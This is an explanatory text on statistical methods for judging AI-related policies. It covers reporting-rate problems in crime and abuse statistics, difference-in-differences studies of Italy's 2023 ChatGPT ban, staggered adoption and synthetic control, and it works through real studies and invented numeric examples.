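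Countries' counts of reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) do not measure the same thing, partly because they depend on which apps people use. Five companies sent more than three quarters of all reports in 2025, so a country whose inhabitants mostly use a domestic messaging service that never reports to NCMEC would look almost free of abuse. The reports also follow the American legal definition, and Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reports that only slightly more than half of the tips that reach Germany's federal police this way concern anything criminal under German law. The *Annual Report* of INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, notes that countries differ on who counts as a child. Companies infer the country from the user's internet connection, which NCMEC's *2023 Reports by Country* (2024) says proxies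 and anonymizers can distort. In more than 10% of the industry's reports, NCMEC could not tell where the offence took place, and one report can count towards several countries.

Changes over time can be just as misleading. India's reports fell from 8.9 million in 2023 to 2.3 million in 2024, according to State of Children's *Country-Specific Reports of Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse (OCSEA), 2021–2024*. Abuse in India is very unlikely to have dropped by three quarters in a year. In 2024 NCMEC began letting companies bundle reports about the same viral incident, and Meta had just started to encrypt Messenger conversations by default, which limits what it can detect.

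A country's rank also depends on what people count. *Into the Light Index* (Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) compares several sources by region. North America and Western Europe host the largest shares of the abuse material that hotlines find, partly because they have so many data centres. On file-sharing networks, where investigators can trace files to the devices holding them, Western Europe's share is 46% to 48% and North America's is only 5% to 6%. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that a high count may reflect good detection and that such counts are not a proxy for the number of crimes.

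### Swedish rape statistics

Police records vary in the same way, and Sweden is the standard example. Its police recorded about 63 rapes per 100,000 people in 2010, the highest rate in Europe. That was three times Norway's rate and about thirty times India's, but few criminologists believe that rape was actually thirty times as common in Sweden as in India.

One reason for the gap is that countries define rape differently. In 2005 Sweden widened its definition to include the sexual exploitation of people who are asleep or very drunk, which had been a lesser offence. Since July 2018 prosecutors there have had to show only that the victim did not take part voluntarily, without having to show force or threats. Where the law requires force, police record many of the same acts as a different offence or not at all.

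Counting rules add to the difference. If a woman tells Swedish police that her husband raped her every week for a year, they record 52 offences, while a country that counts cases would record one. Sweden also counts an offence when someone reports it and keeps it in the statistics even if investigators later decide that no crime took place, whereas German police enter a case only once they have finished investigating. Swedish victims may also be more willing to go to the police, although this is the hardest part to measure. Even modest differences multiply into a large gap. If a broader law leads to 1.5 times as many recorded cases, the counting rules double that, and victims report twice as often, one country will record six times as many rapes as another where rape is equally common.

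Sweden may still have more sexual violence than its neighbours to the south. In a survey of 42,000 women published by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights in 2014, 46% of those in Sweden said they had experienced physical or sexual violence since the age of 15, against an EU average of 33%. Sweden's figure is only about 1.4 times the average, and even this gap may partly reflect how freely women speak to an interviewer, or what they regard as violence.

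Conviction figures can also change when the law changes. Sweden's national crime-prevention council counted 190 rape convictions in 2017 and 333 in 2019, after the consent law took effect. This increase alone doesn't show that rape became more common.

### How much AI does a country use?

Figures on exposure also have a reporting rate, which is the share of actual use that a given method picks up. Researchers have three main methods of measuring use.

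| Method | What it counts | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | Visits to AI sites, by apparent location | VPNs, weak coverage of some countries, AI inside other products |
| Surveys | People who say that they use AI | Faulty memory, unclear questions, AI that people use without knowing it |
| Company data | Activity on the company's own products | Use of rival products, shared or multiple accounts, countries where the company has few customers |

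*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), a World Bank paper, measures use by estimated traffic to the 60 most visited AI tools. In April 2025, 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. The method is the same in every country and does not rely on people's memory. But the data come from a company that covers traffic from Google best and traffic from Baidu poorly, so estimates for China are less accurate.

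VPNs distort the figures for small countries most. In a hypothetical example, a large country has 50 million internet users, a small one has 2 million, and 20% of each group use a chatbot. If 10% of the large country's chatbot users, a million people, connect through a VPN that makes them appear to be in the small country, measured use falls from 20% to 18% in the large country but rises from 20% to 70% in the small one. A study comparing the two would find a large difference in exposure, even though actual use is the same.

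Figures on AI use increasingly miss AI built into other products. Liu and colleagues left out general services with AI features, such as the search engine Bing, and their data do not capture use through Siri or through software that calls a model in the background. Apple's decision to keep Siri AI off European iPhones, for example, might not affect traffic to AI sites. Surveys could capture such use, but only if people know that the feature is AI. Microsoft can measure AI use in its own products but has to extrapolate to other companies' products.

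Errors that vary at random between countries usually make AI look less influential than it is. If true use has a variance of 100 across countries and random measurement error adds 25, the estimated slope between use and an outcome shrinks to 100 / 125, or 80% of its true size. Errors that are correlated with income or censorship can bias the slope in either direction. Restrictions are a particular problem because people turn to VPNs when a chatbot is blocked, so traffic data overstate the fall in use.

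### Which reporting differences cancel

Comparing changes instead of levels removes some of these problems. Write R for recorded events, H for real events and r for the reporting rate, so that R = H × r in each country and year. For a treated country T and a control country C, before (1) and after (2) a new law,

(R_T2 / R_T1) / (R_C2 / R_C1) = [(H_T2 / H_T1) / (H_C2 / H_C1)] × [(r_T2 / r_T1) / (r_C2 / r_C1)].

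Researchers can calculate the left side. They want to know the first bracket, which is the relative change in harm. The second bracket is the relative change in reporting. It equals 1 if each country's reporting rate stays constant, even if the two rates are far apart, so Sweden's counting rules don't distort the comparison as long as Sweden keeps them. It also equals 1 if both rates change by the same factor. For example, when ChatGPT moved to a new web address in May 2024, the traffic data briefly counted some visits twice. An error like that cancels if it affects every country equally.

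A constant recording rate cancels out of percentage changes but not absolute ones. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 real frauds, rising to 1,100, and one records 60% of them while the other records 20%. The first country's count goes from 600 to 660 and the second's from 200 to 220. Both rise by 10%, but the first rises by 60 frauds and the second by 20. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in control places from the change in the treated one, so with raw counts it would find an effect of 40 if the first country were the treated one. False entries distort percentages too. If 200 of a country's 400 records are false and stay at 200 while real events double, the count rises by only 50%.

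A change in reporting that the law itself causes does not cancel, because it happens only in the treated country and at exactly the moment under study. Suppose that a country bans AI tools that undress people in photographs and opens a hotline for victims on the same day, and that the ban works:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases, treated country | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| Reporting rate, treated country | 20% | 30% | +50% |
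| Recorded cases, treated country | 200 | 240 | +20% |
| Recorded cases, control country | 400 | 400 | 0% |

The comparison suggests that the ban raised abuse by a fifth, when it actually cut abuse by a fifth. Adding more control countries or more years of data would not fix this. Researchers need to know how much the reporting rate changed, for instance from surveys that ask the public the same questions before and after the ban. Dividing the growth in recorded abuse (a factor of 1.2) by the growth in reporting (a factor of 1.5) gives the correct answer of 0.8.

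Real laws have changed reporting by far more than 50%. The REPORT Act of 2024 made American companies report suspected child sex trafficking as well as abuse images. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes to the act a more than twelvefold rise in trafficking reports from online platforms, from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. The effect is more extreme when a law creates a new offence. By mid-2025 American states had passed more than three dozen laws against AI-made abuse images of children. If a state had no such offence before, its count for the previous year is zero, so the percentage change is undefined and any case looks like an increase.

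Laws can also lower the count. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to bar messaging services from scanning for abuse material, and NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* estimates that this reduced reports for EU countries by about 58%. A temporary exemption then allowed scanning again until it lapsed on 3 April 2026. Germany's federal police had warned that tips would drop drastically, but Meister found that they were still receiving more than 10,000 a month after the lapse, only slightly fewer than before. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had kept scanning on other legal grounds, whereas Facebook had switched its scanning off in 2020. The EU has since restored the exemption. Nearly the same legal change thus had a large effect on reports the first time and almost none the second, so researchers cannot adjust for a new law's effect by using the effect of an earlier one.

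Bans on AI tools also complicate comparisons, because reports about a tool's users often come from the company behind it. In the first half of 2025 OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,000 AI-related reports. Stability AI, whose image generators people can run on their own computers, sent fewer than 30. If a country blocked OpenAI's products and offenders switched to a generator on their own computers, reports from that country would fall sharply even if the number of images stayed the same.

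## What can be learned when one country bans an AI tool and others do not?

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the control places from the change in the treated place, so it needs only four figures. Suppose Italy bans a chatbot and an index of its programmers' output falls from 100 to 80, while the index in countries without a ban falls from 100 to 95.

| | Before | After | Change |
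|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Control countries | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Difference | 0 | −15 | −15 |

Italian output fell by 20 points. Judging by the control countries, 5 of those points would have been lost even without the ban, perhaps because a holiday fell in the second period. The estimated effect of the ban is therefore −15 points.

With T for Italy, C for the control countries, and 1 and 2 for the two periods, the estimate splits into two parts:

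estimate = [Y_T2(1) − Y_T2(0)] + {[Y_T2(0) − Y_T1(0)] − [Y_C2(0) − Y_C1(0)]}.

The first bracket is the effect of the ban. The part in braces is the change Italy would have seen without the ban, minus the change in the control countries. The parallel trends assumption is that this difference is zero. If Italians take a longer holiday and their output would have fallen by 12 without the ban, the ban's effect is −8 and the remaining −7 comes from the longer holiday.

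The parallel trends assumption does not require countries to start at the same level, but when they don't, the estimated effect depends on whether "the same change" means points or percentages. Suppose Italy went from 100 to 80 after its ban while the control countries went from 200 to 190, a loss of 10 points or 5%. Italy's counterfactual would then be 90 if the change is measured in points or 95 if it is measured in percentages, and the estimated effect would be −10 or −15 points.

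The formula also assumes no anticipation, meaning that the coming ban did not affect the "before" figure. Suppose programmers heard about the ban early and rushed their work, which pushed Italy's "before" figure up from 96 to 100. Without the ban, Italy would have gone from 96 to 91, so the true effect is −11.

To judge whether parallel trends is plausible, researchers plot the weekly gap between Italy and the control countries in the months before the ban. If the gap was already widening, parallel trends is doubtful, because the gap would probably have kept widening without the ban. A steady gap makes parallel trends more believable, but it cannot rule out an event that affected only Italy in the week of the ban. Noisy data can also hide a trend. The economist Jonathan Roth showed in *Pretest with Caution* (2022) that the usual tests often miss departures from parallel trends large enough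 to bias the estimate by as much as the effect under study.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' chat histories to others. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italian internet addresses on 31 March. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

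Italy's ban is an unusually clean event for researchers to study. The authority acted over privacy, not because Italian firms or programmers were doing badly, so the usual concern that poor outcomes prompted the policy hardly applies. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that no press article had hinted at a ban, so people are unlikely to have anticipated it. Everyone lost access on the same day, whereas people usually choose when to adopt a tool, and the keenest adopt it first. The ban also ended, so researchers can check whether outcomes returned to normal.

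Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* while the ban was still in force. They followed just over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

The 50% fall is in one measure, publishing a release, among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On an average day 2.4% of this group published a release (a packaged version of a program for others to install), and the ban is estimated to have lowered this share by 1.2 percentage points. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so the estimate amounts to about 23 fewer occasions over two days on which a user published a release. Total activity and two broader measures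 of output did not change significantly in this group, and none of the four measures did among other users. When there is no real effect, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one result that is significant at the 5% level.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, and reached a different conclusion. They compared 36,358 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April. The main outcome, whether a user produced anything on a given day, did not change significantly overall, although Italians closed about a third fewer "issues", which are bug reports and requests. Among users with accounts from 2017 or later, whom they class as less experienced, the share producing something rose by 1.9 percentage points, or about 8%. Project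 owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been misleading people who could not spot its mistakes. They cite an analysis in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

Their placebo tests, which run the same analysis where no effect should appear, make me less confident in the gain than they are. Easter fell on 9 April in 2023, so the days after the ban were also the days before Easter. When they repeated the analysis for the week before Easter 2022, before ChatGPT existed, they found a gain of 1.6 points for less experienced Italians. This is not statistically significant, but it is nearly as large as the 1.9-point gain after the ban. The rise in acceptance of proposed changes is more robust, and it remains significant after correcting for the number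 of tests. But in a placebo test set one week earlier, the same measure fell in Italy just before the ban, by about half as much as it later rose, so part of the rise may be a return to normal.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period, using data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. They measured output as the number of new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to change shared projects. After matching Italians to similar users abroad and adjusting for working days, they found that Italians' output was 6.4% lower during the ban and returned to normal afterwards.

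They present this as a 6.4% gain from access to ChatGPT, but the effect of losing a tool can differ from the effect of getting one. People who had relied on ChatGPT for months may have lost habits they would still have had if it had never existed. The newest quarter of users, whose output fell by 15%, were still about 8% below their earlier level in the month after ChatGPT came back. The abstract also attributes a 9.6% rise in "knowledge sharing" (reviews, bug reports and discussions) to access. But knowledge sharing did not change significantly during the ban. The 9.6% rise is from before the ban to after it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. Developers may simply have been catching up on reviews they had put off.

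Bonabi and colleagues also publish weekly estimates, which show how much an analysis of earlier trends can settle. Averaged over four weeks at a time, Italian output relative to the control countries looks like this, with the last week before the ban set to 100:

| Period | Italian output relative to controls |
|---|---|
| Weeks 8 to 5 before the ban | 104.2 |
| Weeks 4 to 1 before the ban | 99.3 |
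| Ban | 95.3 |
| Four weeks after the ban | 100.8 |

Bonabi and colleagues take it as support for parallel trends that none of the weekly figures before the ban differs significantly from 100. However, a single week would have had to differ by some 7 to 9 points to be significant, so the test could easily miss a gap as large as the estimated effect. That estimate also depends on the baseline, since the ban cut output by about 9% relative to the first four weeks but by 4% relative to the last four before the ban. If the earlier decline would have continued without the ban, output in those weeks would have been about 94.4 anyway, and the ban had no effect.

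The recovery is the best reason to reject that last reading, since a steady decline would not have reversed just as the ban ended. Rambachan and Roth offer a sensible way to report such cases in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023). They calculate how large a departure from parallel trends would overturn a result, and compare it with the departures seen beforehand. Here, those earlier departures were about as large as the effect.

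### Share prices, analysts and hotel reviews

Bertomeu and colleagues studied 228 Italian listed companies and 228 similar ones in the rest of the EU and the UK. Within each group, they compared industries such as information and professional services, where AI can do many of the tasks, with less exposed ones. Shares in exposed Italian companies returned 8.7% less during the ban than the comparison predicted. The researchers found no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole.

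Those two findings are compatible, because a gap between exposed and other companies can open when the first group loses or when the second gains. One explanation the paper offers is that less exposed companies may have benefited when rivals lost a cheap tool. But 8.7% is a lot for a month without a chatbot, since a company valued at 15 times its annual profit would lose about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors must have feared lasting restrictions, or something else was lowering these share prices. The exposed industries' prices did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits either explanation. The calculation also gives large companies more weight, and the "information" industry includes telecoms operators, so bad news about one big operator could account for part of the gap.

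The published version, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, focuses on financial analysts, where the design is stronger. It compares analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who cover the same Italian company, so news about the company affects both groups. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban. Software that detects AI-written text also showed that they used AI less, which is direct evidence that the ban changed exposure. Anything else that kept analysts in Italy from working, such as the national holiday on 25 April, would still bias the comparison.

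Other researchers have used the same four-week ban to study different outcomes. Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with those in Germany and France, and concluded that access to ChatGPT increases the number of reviews people write on desktop devices. Many guests at Italian hotels are foreigners who could use ChatGPT once they got home, so the ban affected only some of the people reviewing those hotels.

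### Why one ban produced different answers

| Study | Controls | Outcome | Period after the ban began | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Austria, France | Publishing a release | 2 working days | −50% among users with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Austria, France, Spain | Any output on a day | 4 working days | No clear effect overall; about +8% among less experienced users |
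| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Number of contributions | 4 weeks | −6.4%; −15% among the newest users |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023 version | Matched European companies | Share returns | 4 weeks | −8.7% for exposed companies relative to others |

Share prices and lines of code need not move together, because investors care about future profits. The conflict over novice programmers is harder to dismiss, because the studies found effects with opposite signs using the same platform and the same ban.

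The weekly figures from Bonabi and colleagues don't support their suggestion that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied too few days to capture how software gets made. The largest drop, 7.9%, came between 1 and 7 April, the week that Kreitmeir and Raschky also studied, and both studies used the week before as the baseline.

The outcome measure could explain some of the difference. A few very active programmers dominate a count of contributions. Italians saved 5.3 changes a week on average, with a standard deviation of 16.6. The total can fall when those few slow down, even if more people than usual contribute a little. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also find an increase among less experienced users when they count contributions, so the choice of measure cannot explain the whole difference.

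The samples differ as well. "Less experienced" means the newer half of accounts in one study, and "novice" means the newest quarter in the other. Bonabi and colleagues included people who were active at any time in 16 weeks, then dropped those without a close match. Kreitmeir and Raschky included only people who were active on the eight days they compared. Because that rule depends partly on what people did after the ban began, it can distort the comparison.

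Both studies use France as a control, but their other control countries differ. Public holidays also vary between countries. The Thursday before Easter, for example, is a holiday in most of Spain, which lowers output there and makes Italian output look higher by comparison. Kreitmeir and Raschky get similar results when they leave out any one of their three control countries, but they acknowledge that objective criteria for choosing controls are hard to find. The share-price comparison could be biased if the ban also affected the control countries. France, Spain and Germany announced investigations of ChatGPT in April, and investors may have feared bans there. Bertomeu and colleagues found much the same gap when they used only British companies as controls.

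### Getting around the ban

OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses, so people in Italy could still use ChatGPT if they appeared to be elsewhere. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on Monday 3 April and were 21 points higher on average that week. They also studied Tor, a network that hides users' locations by passing their traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. Use of Tor through "bridges", which are entry points missing from the public list, rose by roughly 10%, while use through ordinary entry points did not change.

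The VPN searches are more convincing evidence than the rise in Tor bridge use. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people chose bridges so that ChatGPT would be less likely to block them. But a bridge hides only the point where a user enters Tor, and a website sees the point where the traffic leaves it, so a bridge was no better than an ordinary relay for reaching ChatGPT. People may not have known this, or bridge use may have risen for another reason.

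When people get around a ban, the estimate of its effect is usually too small. Suppose 30% of Italian programmers used ChatGPT and a quarter of them got around the ban. Then only 22.5% of programmers lost access, and a 6.4% fall in average output means those programmers' output fell by 28%. Switching to other tools also tends to make the estimate too small. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as the programmer types, kept working in Italy, and Microsoft's Bing had been rolling out a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology since February.

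Evading a ban takes time, which can also make an estimate too large. In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky thought output probably fell because programmers were busy setting up VPNs. If so, the two-day slump is a real effect of the ban but does not measure what ChatGPT contributes to programming. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by analysing only the first week, assuming that few people had a VPN yet, but the search data suggest that Italians were looking for VPNs that week.

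Some groups can also evade a ban more easily than others. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that many programmers work alone or for small firms, whereas a large company may forbid VPNs on its network. A ban could therefore affect banks even if it barely affects programmers.

### 88,022 users in three countries

Bonabi and colleagues estimate that the standard error of their 6.4% figure, meaning the typical size of the error that chance produces, is 2.1 percentage points. An effect three times its standard error would normally be strong evidence. But they calculated the standard error as though users' output varied independently, apart from the general ups and downs that all three countries share. Users in Italy also share school holidays, strikes, deadlines and the ban itself.

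A user's output can be modeled as the sum of that user's usual level, a change common to all countries, the effect of the ban, a shock shared by everyone in the user's country, and individual noise. Averaging over thousands of users removes nearly all the individual noise but none of the country's shock. If such shocks typically move a country's average output by 3% in each period, the variance of Italy's change from one period to the next is 3² + 3² = 18, and the variance of the average change in two control countries is 18 / 2 = 9. The standard error from country shocks alone is then √27, or 5.2 points, however many users there are. Combining it with the 2.1-point standard error gives 5.6, and a fall of 6.4% is no longer statistically significant. With shocks of 1% instead, the combined standard error would be 2.7 and the fall would still be significant. Data from three countries provide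 little evidence about which shock size is closer to the truth.

The formula for neighbouring countries that resemble one another leads to the same conclusion. If each country has about 29,000 users, all equally exposed to the ban, and the correlation in output between users in the same country is just 0.001, then 88,022 users provide as much information as about 2,900 independent ones.

In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan invented laws, assigned them to US states at random and estimated their effects on women's wages. With conventional standard errors, up to 45% of these imaginary laws appeared significant at the 5% level, because a state's shocks persist from year to year. The usual fix is to treat each state or country as a single cluster, but that requires many clusters and doesn't work when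 only one of them has the law.

In 2011, Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber proposed an alternative in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*. They use the control places to estimate how large local shocks usually are. They measure how far each control's outcome strayed from the common pattern, then check whether the treated place strayed further than the controls normally do. The method requires many controls and assumes that shocks in the treated place are like those elsewhere.

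A simple placebo test is to pretend that each country in turn had imposed the ban. If Italy's fall were the largest among the 27 EU members, the chance of that happening with no real effect would be 1 in 27, or 3.7%. With two control countries the lowest possible figure is 1 in 3, and with three it is 1 in 4, so neither GitHub study could have passed such a test with the controls it used. Both could have added more, because GitHub has users all over Europe. For VPN searches and Tor, Kreitmeir and Raschky used 25 EU countries and a form of synthetic control, which weights untreated places to match the treated one. Earlier dates can also serve as placebos. GitHub's public records go back more than a decade, which is enough to check how often Italian output falls by 6% for four weeks without a ban.

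### When countries act at different dates

Italy acted alone and on a single day. Laws usually spread more slowly. American states, for example, passed laws against AI-made abuse images of children in different years, a pattern researchers call staggered adoption. For a long time, their standard tool for studying it was a regression with two-way fixed effects, which gives each place its own constant level, gives each year a change common to all places, and estimates a single effect for the law.

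Suppose two countries would each have 100 fraud cases a year without a ban on some AI tool. A ban prevents 10 cases in its first year and 40 in its second, as the police get better at enforcing it. Country A introduces its ban in year 2 and country B in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Country B | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Between years 1 and 2, A's cases fall by 10 while cases in B, which has no ban yet, stay the same, giving a correct estimate of −10. Between years 2 and 3, B's cases fall by 10, but A's fall by 30 because its ban is becoming more effective. With A as the control, B's ban seems to have added 20 cases. The regression averages the two estimates and gives +5, which suggests that bans increase fraud, although they prevented 20 cases a year on average.

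Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021) that the regression's single estimate is always a weighted average of every possible two-by-two comparison, including those that use already treated places as controls. The weights depend on the groups' sizes and when they were treated. If a ban had the same effect every year, the second comparison would also give −10 and there would be no bias. The effects of laws against AI-made images are unlikely to be so steady, because police and courts need time to learn how to use them.

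Modern methods avoid using already treated places as controls. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each year and each group of places that acted at the same time, using as controls only places that have not yet acted or never do, and then average the results. In the example, their method gives −10 for year 2 and no estimate for year 3, because no untreated country is left. If a third country had stayed at 100 without a ban, the method would recover all three effects: −10 and −40 for A, and −10 for B. Another approach fits a model to the untreated observations only and uses it to predict what the treated places would have looked like without the law. Researchers who still prefer the old regression can use Goodman-Bacon's formula to report how much of its weight falls on already treated controls.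 All of these methods still rely on parallel trends, so, as with the two-by-two table, their results would be misleading if a country's police practice changed in the same year as the law.

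## Can a blend of other countries stand in for the one that changed?

In difference-in-differences, researchers choose the control countries themselves, and those who studied Italy's ChatGPT ban chose different ones. Synthetic control makes the choice more systematic. It compares the treated place with a weighted average of untreated places, using weights that make the average track the treated place as closely as possible before the change. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003, and Abadie later developed it with Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller.

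### Building the blend

Researchers first choose the donor pool, the untreated places they can use in the average. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), studied the tobacco control programme that California adopted in 1988. They excluded states that had started large programmes of their own or raised cigarette taxes steeply, which left 38 donors.

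Next they look for the weights. Write Y_Tt for the outcome in the treated place in year t, Y_kt for the outcome in donor k, and w_k for that donor's weight. No weight may be negative, and together they must add up to 1. The best weights are those that minimise

Σ_t (Y_Tt − Σ_k w_k Y_kt)²,

where t runs over the years before the change. The estimated effect in any later year is the gap

Y_Tt − Σ_k w_k Y_kt.

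For California, the gap in 2000 was about 26 packs of cigarettes per person per year.

Suppose a country bans a voice-cloning tool at the end of year 3, and three donor countries have no ban. The figures are invented and show frauds per 100,000 people.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated country | 79 | 87 | 99 | 95 |
| Donor A | 100 | 110 | 130 | 140 |
| Donor B | 60 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
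| Donor C | 150 | 140 | 160 | 150 |
| Half A, half B | 80 | 85 | 100 | 110 |

A blend of half A and half B differs from the treated country by 1, 2 and 1 in the first three years. The usual summary of these errors is the square root of their average square, here √(6/3) = 1.4. With 60% A and 40% B it would be 5.3, and with equal weights on all three donors 20.8. No other weights fit better than half and half, so donor C gets a weight of zero. The estimated effect of the ban is 95 − 110 = −15. Difference-in-differences with all three donors weighted equally would give only −8, because C's fraud rate hardly grew.

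Researchers often match other characteristics as well as past outcomes. They then minimise Σ_m v_m (X_Tm − Σ_k w_k X_km)², where X_m is a characteristic such as inflation and v_m is its importance. They usually choose the v_m so that the blend tracks the outcome well.

### West Germany after 1990

In the classic example, *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method* (2015), Abadie and colleagues estimated the economic cost to West Germany of reunifying with the poorer East. They used data from 1960 to 2003 and a donor pool of 16 rich countries. The best blend was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. The other 11 countries got no weight.

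| Before reunification | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany | Average of the 16 donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head, dollars | 15,809 | 15,802 | 15,038 |
| Trade as % of GDP | 56.8 | 56.9 | 35.3 |
| Inflation, % | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Adults with secondary schooling, % | 55.5 | 55.2 | 44.4 |

The two GDP series stayed close together for thirty years and began to separate in about 1992. In *Synthetic Control with Prediction Intervals*, Mendez (2026) estimates that by 2003 West Germany's GDP per head was $3,465 lower than the blend's, a gap of about 11% of GDP. Changing the rules for choosing weights changes the size of the gap but not its direction.

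Abadie and colleagues also worked out the weights that an ordinary regression implicitly gives the same countries. Greece gets −0.09, Portugal −0.08 and Italy −0.05. If Greek income had been $1,000 higher, the regression's estimate of West Germany's income without reunification would have been $90 lower, which makes little sense. Ruling out negative weights prevents this. It also lets readers judge whether the blend is sensible, because anyone who knows about Austria in the 1990s can say whether it is a good stand-in.

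### Ranking the placebos

A gap after the change may be just the kind of gap that the method tends to produce. To check, researchers repeat the analysis with each donor in turn as a placebo, and for every country divide the typical gap after the change by the typical miss before. Doing this for the fraud example, with the truly treated country left out of the placebo runs, gives:

| Country analysed as treated | Typical miss before | Gap after | Ratio |
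|---|---|---|---|
| Treated country | 1.4 | −15 | 10.6 |
| Donor A | 8.6 | +20 | 2.3 |
| Donor B | 50.7 | −60 | 1.2 |
| Donor C | 37.9 | +10 | 0.3 |

Donors A and B have larger gaps than the treated country, but their blends fit poorly even before the change. The ratio adjusts for this, and the treated country ranks first. The p-value is its rank divided by the number of countries in the ranking, here 1/4. With 19 donors the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so a study with fewer donors cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the effect. With the 38 donors in the California study, the smallest possible p-value is 1/39, or 2.6%. West Germany ranked first of 17, which gives 5.9%.

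This p-value measures how unusual the treated country is among the donor countries. It would be the probability of a false alarm if the treatment had been assigned to countries at random, but treatment was not random.

The German ranking is also less secure than it looked. Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, found that the GDP figures were in each year's current dollars, although the article described them as 2002 dollars. Abadie and colleagues conceded this in *Erratum* (2025) and said that the percentage effects are unchanged. When they redid the analysis in 1990 dollars, no main weight changed by more than 0.01 and West Germany still ranked first, but its ratio fell from above 15 to about 4. The ratio fell because a $100 miss in 1960 is worth more than $300 in 1990 dollars, which makes the early fit look worse.

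Francis went further and tried every year from 1960 to 2003 as the base year for prices. West Germany's p-value was below 0.10, which requires ranking first among the 17 countries, for only 8 of the 44 base years. An earlier re-analysis, *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited* (2018), found that West Germany's gap hardly varied with technical choices, whereas the placebo results varied a lot. The finding that reunification lowered West German incomes is therefore more reliable than its p-value.

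Software errors can also make results look too certain. Until December 2025, gsynth, a widely used package that applies a related method to several treated places at once, skipped a step when estimating uncertainty under one of its settings. This made the reported uncertainty ranges far too narrow, as Xu (2026) acknowledges in *A Response to Green and Aronow (2026)*. After the error was corrected, most of the affected findings in three articles in a leading political science journal were no longer statistically significant.

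### When a blend can be trusted

Abadie (2021) warns that "perfunctory applications" of synthetic control may fail because they ignore the setting and the data. The fraud example contains one such failure. Donor B has the lowest fraud rate and donor C the highest, so no average of other donors can match either. A treated country has to fall within the range of its donors, so the country with the highest AI use in the world has no valid blend on that measure. A researcher who builds one anyway will mistake a constant gap for an effect.

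Donor countries must also be unaffected by the treatment, even indirectly. Austria borders Germany and makes up 42% of the blend. If reunification raised Austrian GDP by 1%, for instance through exports to the East, it raised the blend's GDP by 0.42% and overstated West Germany's loss by the same amount.

The requirement that donors have no large shocks of their own is harder to apply. Abadie and colleagues excluded Canada, Finland, Ireland and Sweden because of structural shocks during the period. Francis objects that these countries did badly in the 1990s, so leaving them out could exaggerate West Germany's loss. Francis has a point, since researchers who know how each donor fared can hardly avoid being influenced by it. But Japan, whose economy stagnated through the same decade, stayed in the pool with a weight of 16%. The treated place must also be free of other shocks, and critics of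 research on Oregon's drug law argue that fentanyl's arrival there broke that condition.

The study also has to run long enough afterwards. One that stopped in 1991 would have found no cost of reunification.

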